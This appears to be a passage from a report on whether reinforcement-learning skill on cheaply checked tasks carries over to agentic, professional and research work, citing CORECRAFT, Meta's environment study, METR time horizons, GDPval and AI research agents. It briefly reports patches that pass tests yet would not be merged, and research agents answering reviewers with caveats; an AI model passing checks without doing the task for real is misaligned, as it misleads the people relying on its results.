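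Conversation is easy to check in this experiment, because the reward model scores every reply. The human preferences it was trained on may also resemble how the model judges score replies, which would favour the copy trained on conversation. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but ranked the copies in the same order, scoring the conversation copy 21.9 on AlpacaEval and the mathematics copy that used the answer key 8.9.

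Practice on mathematics problems with an answer key left the GPQA Diamond score of Yin and colleagues' model unchanged at 43.4 per cent, but raised that of Huan and colleagues' larger model by 15 points. How much skill carries over therefore depends on the model and the training as well as on the subjects practised and tested.

### From one simulated company to other workplaces

Surge AI, which sells training environments, tested transfer on work that requires software tools and takes longer than exam questions or chats, which need only a single reply. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, as a customer-support agent for Corecraft, a simulated seller of computer parts. The agent can use 23 tools to search or change over 2,500 company records, including orders, products and warranties. In one task, it has to notice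 that a motherboard won't fit the case the customer ordered, recommend another case and work out the new price.

Experts wrote the tasks and the rubrics, and a model judge gave each attempt a reward equal to the share of criteria it met. GLM 4.6 trained on 1,000 tasks in a single pass, with 16 attempts at each. Expert reviews of those 16,000 attempts at $86 each would have cost about $1.4 million. The model met every criterion on 25.4 per cent of 150 held-out tasks from the same company before training, and on 36.8 per cent after.

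The model also improved outside Corecraft. Its score on a different simulation of retail customer service rose from 68.7 to 76.1 per cent, and its score on a test of making several tool calls at once rose from 91.0 to 95.5. Toolathlon is a set of 108 long tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, that span 32 applications. The model's average score there rose from 18.8 to 25.6 per cent, a gain of about seven tasks, and the number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19.

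Mehta and colleagues suggest that these gains carried over because Corecraft's tasks are realistic and varied and have rubrics written by experts. But they trained only one model and didn't compare Corecraft with a simpler environment, so they can't tell which of these features mattered, if any. They also work for the company that makes Corecraft.

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that realism wasn't the main factor in how well skill carried over to new environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box around a grid. In early experiments, the model got worse in unfamiliar environments as it improved in its training environment.

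Practice at Sokoban carried over to laboratory tasks better than practice at household tasks did, even though household and laboratory tasks both involve picking things up and using them in the right order. Liu and colleagues found that transfer correlated with how much information the agent had to read at each step and how hard it was to plan a solution. Four environments are too few to rule out coincidence, so they tested the effect of information directly by adding a few irrelevant details to what the agent saw. This consistently improved results in the other environments. Having the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its other skills.

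Training on examples before RL protected the model's skill in the environments the examples covered but led to larger drops in skill in the environments they left out.

The two projects' results may be compatible. Corecraft's agent must search many records and plan many steps, so the environment has both of the features that Liu and colleagues consider important, whether or not its realism matters. GLM 4.6 is also over 40 times as large as their Llama model. If Liu and colleagues are right, a developer could get some of the benefit by adding clutter to cheap puzzles, which costs far less than simulating a company. However, neither project tested work that needs an expert's judgement. Software can score the outside tests in both, so they show how skill carries over from one cheaply checked task to another.

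### Practice at checking other solutions

A model can also be trained to judge attempts before it is trained to make them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tried this with a 36-billion-parameter model on problems from programming competitions. They gave it a problem and a proposed solution, and rewarded it for correctly judging whether the solution worked. The model learned to trace the program without running it and to look for inputs that would break it. Its accuracy eventually reached about 89 per cent, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions.

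After further training, this time on solving problems itself, the model solved about 38 per cent of 456 difficult test problems. A model that had practised only solving solved about 33 per cent, or about 23 fewer problems. Both runs used a similar number of tokens per attempt at that point, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gap.

The model that had practised checking had more training overall and had seen 2,000 extra worked examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the practice. But the other model's score had levelled off, which suggests more of the same training wouldn't have helped it much.

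This method can use the same verdict twice, which is an advantage when work is expensive to check. Zhang and colleagues took their 160,000 practice solutions from earlier training runs, in which unit tests had already marked them right or wrong. If a developer had paid experts to review 5,000 engineering designs for one run, the next model could practise predicting those verdicts without using more of the experts' time.

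Learning to judge work doesn't always help a model do it. In Razin and colleagues' experiment with routes through a network, a model learned to recognise valid routes almost perfectly but never wrote one itself. The programming model, by contrast, could already solve some of the problems and then practised solving more. Both checking and solving also required it to understand the same kind of program, so the result doesn't show that practice at finding bugs would help with a business plan.

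### Longer tasks and professional work

Most evidence on whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones comes from trends across models. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives this length as 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from that November. METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with a 16-fold rise in about a year.

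METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because few of those tasks are that long. Most of the tasks involve software, where results are easy to check. Passing an automatic check is also easier than satisfying a colleague. In METR's study of patches that passed their tests, maintainers would have merged only about half.

The trend therefore shows that models can do much longer tasks when software can score the result, but not that they learned to do so from short ones. Developers can practically train models on these long tasks directly, because a job that takes a person 16 hours may take a model an hour or two, and a test suite can then check it in minutes.

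GDPval covers work that is more expensive to check. In 2025, experts rated nearly half of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables, and about 39 per cent of GPT-5's, at least as good as a professional's. Newer models probably do better.

When a newer model scores higher on professional work, such as spreadsheet tasks, there are at least three possible causes. Skill from mathematics and programming may have carried over. The developer may have bought training tasks in the tested field without announcing it, which is plausible because vendors sell imitations of office software for training. Or the model may have learned more from text before reinforcement learning began. The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these caused the improvement.

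Experiments like Yin and colleagues' avoid this problem by comparing copies of the same model with known training data. But they measure the result with exams and model judges, because those are affordable. A developer could make the same kind of comparison using expert reviews. It would give one of two identical copies long practice on tasks that are cheap to check, then train both to write legal briefs and count the expert reviews each needs to reach the same standard. If the unpractised copy needs 5,000 reviews and the practised one needs 1,000, the practice has saved $344,000 in expert checking, minus the cost of the practice itself.

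### Research without an answer key

A research project includes work that is easy to check, such as getting an experiment to run, and decisions that are much harder to judge, such as which experiment would answer the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both at once. It gave them the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' work.

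One question was about how language models' personas are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data differs from the expected data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional money for GPUs.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

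The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but chose a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would.

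Each agent used less than half of its model budget. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, although they needed to design better experiments.

One would expect this pattern if training on tasks that are quick to check had improved engineering more than research judgement. A crash reveals an error in a program within seconds, whereas an expert may need days to explain why an experiment was pointless. The result is consistent with Ord's prediction but doesn't confirm it, because nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what Opus 4.8 was trained on.

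The sample is also very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Nobody gave another human researcher the same six days, so it isn't clear how a person would have scored. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

If the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a developer could use their verdicts as a cheaper source of rewards. So far they have only rejected bad papers, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. To test whether they can tell the difference, someone would also have to give them good unpublished work.

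Repeated rejections can also hide progress. In the test of 12 models, each model had to reproduce a published experiment in which two players argue about which digit an image shows. One player argues for the right digit and the other lies, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which sees only six. The researcher who ran the test listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

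The number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward, but pass-or-fail grading made the ability seem to appear all at once, because almost every attempt failed until GPT-5. Some attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked almost right and had only subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar help its opponent. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts succeeded. The agents that scored 1 and 2 out of 6 may likewise be much closer to publishable research than earlier models were, even though authors would have rejected both.

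That test covers one task, with three attempts per model. The experiment was public, so newer models may have been trained on more text about it. The researcher could write the 14 requirements because somebody had already worked out how to do the experiment. For a new research question, an expert would first have to decide what a good answer requires, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at much the same thing.
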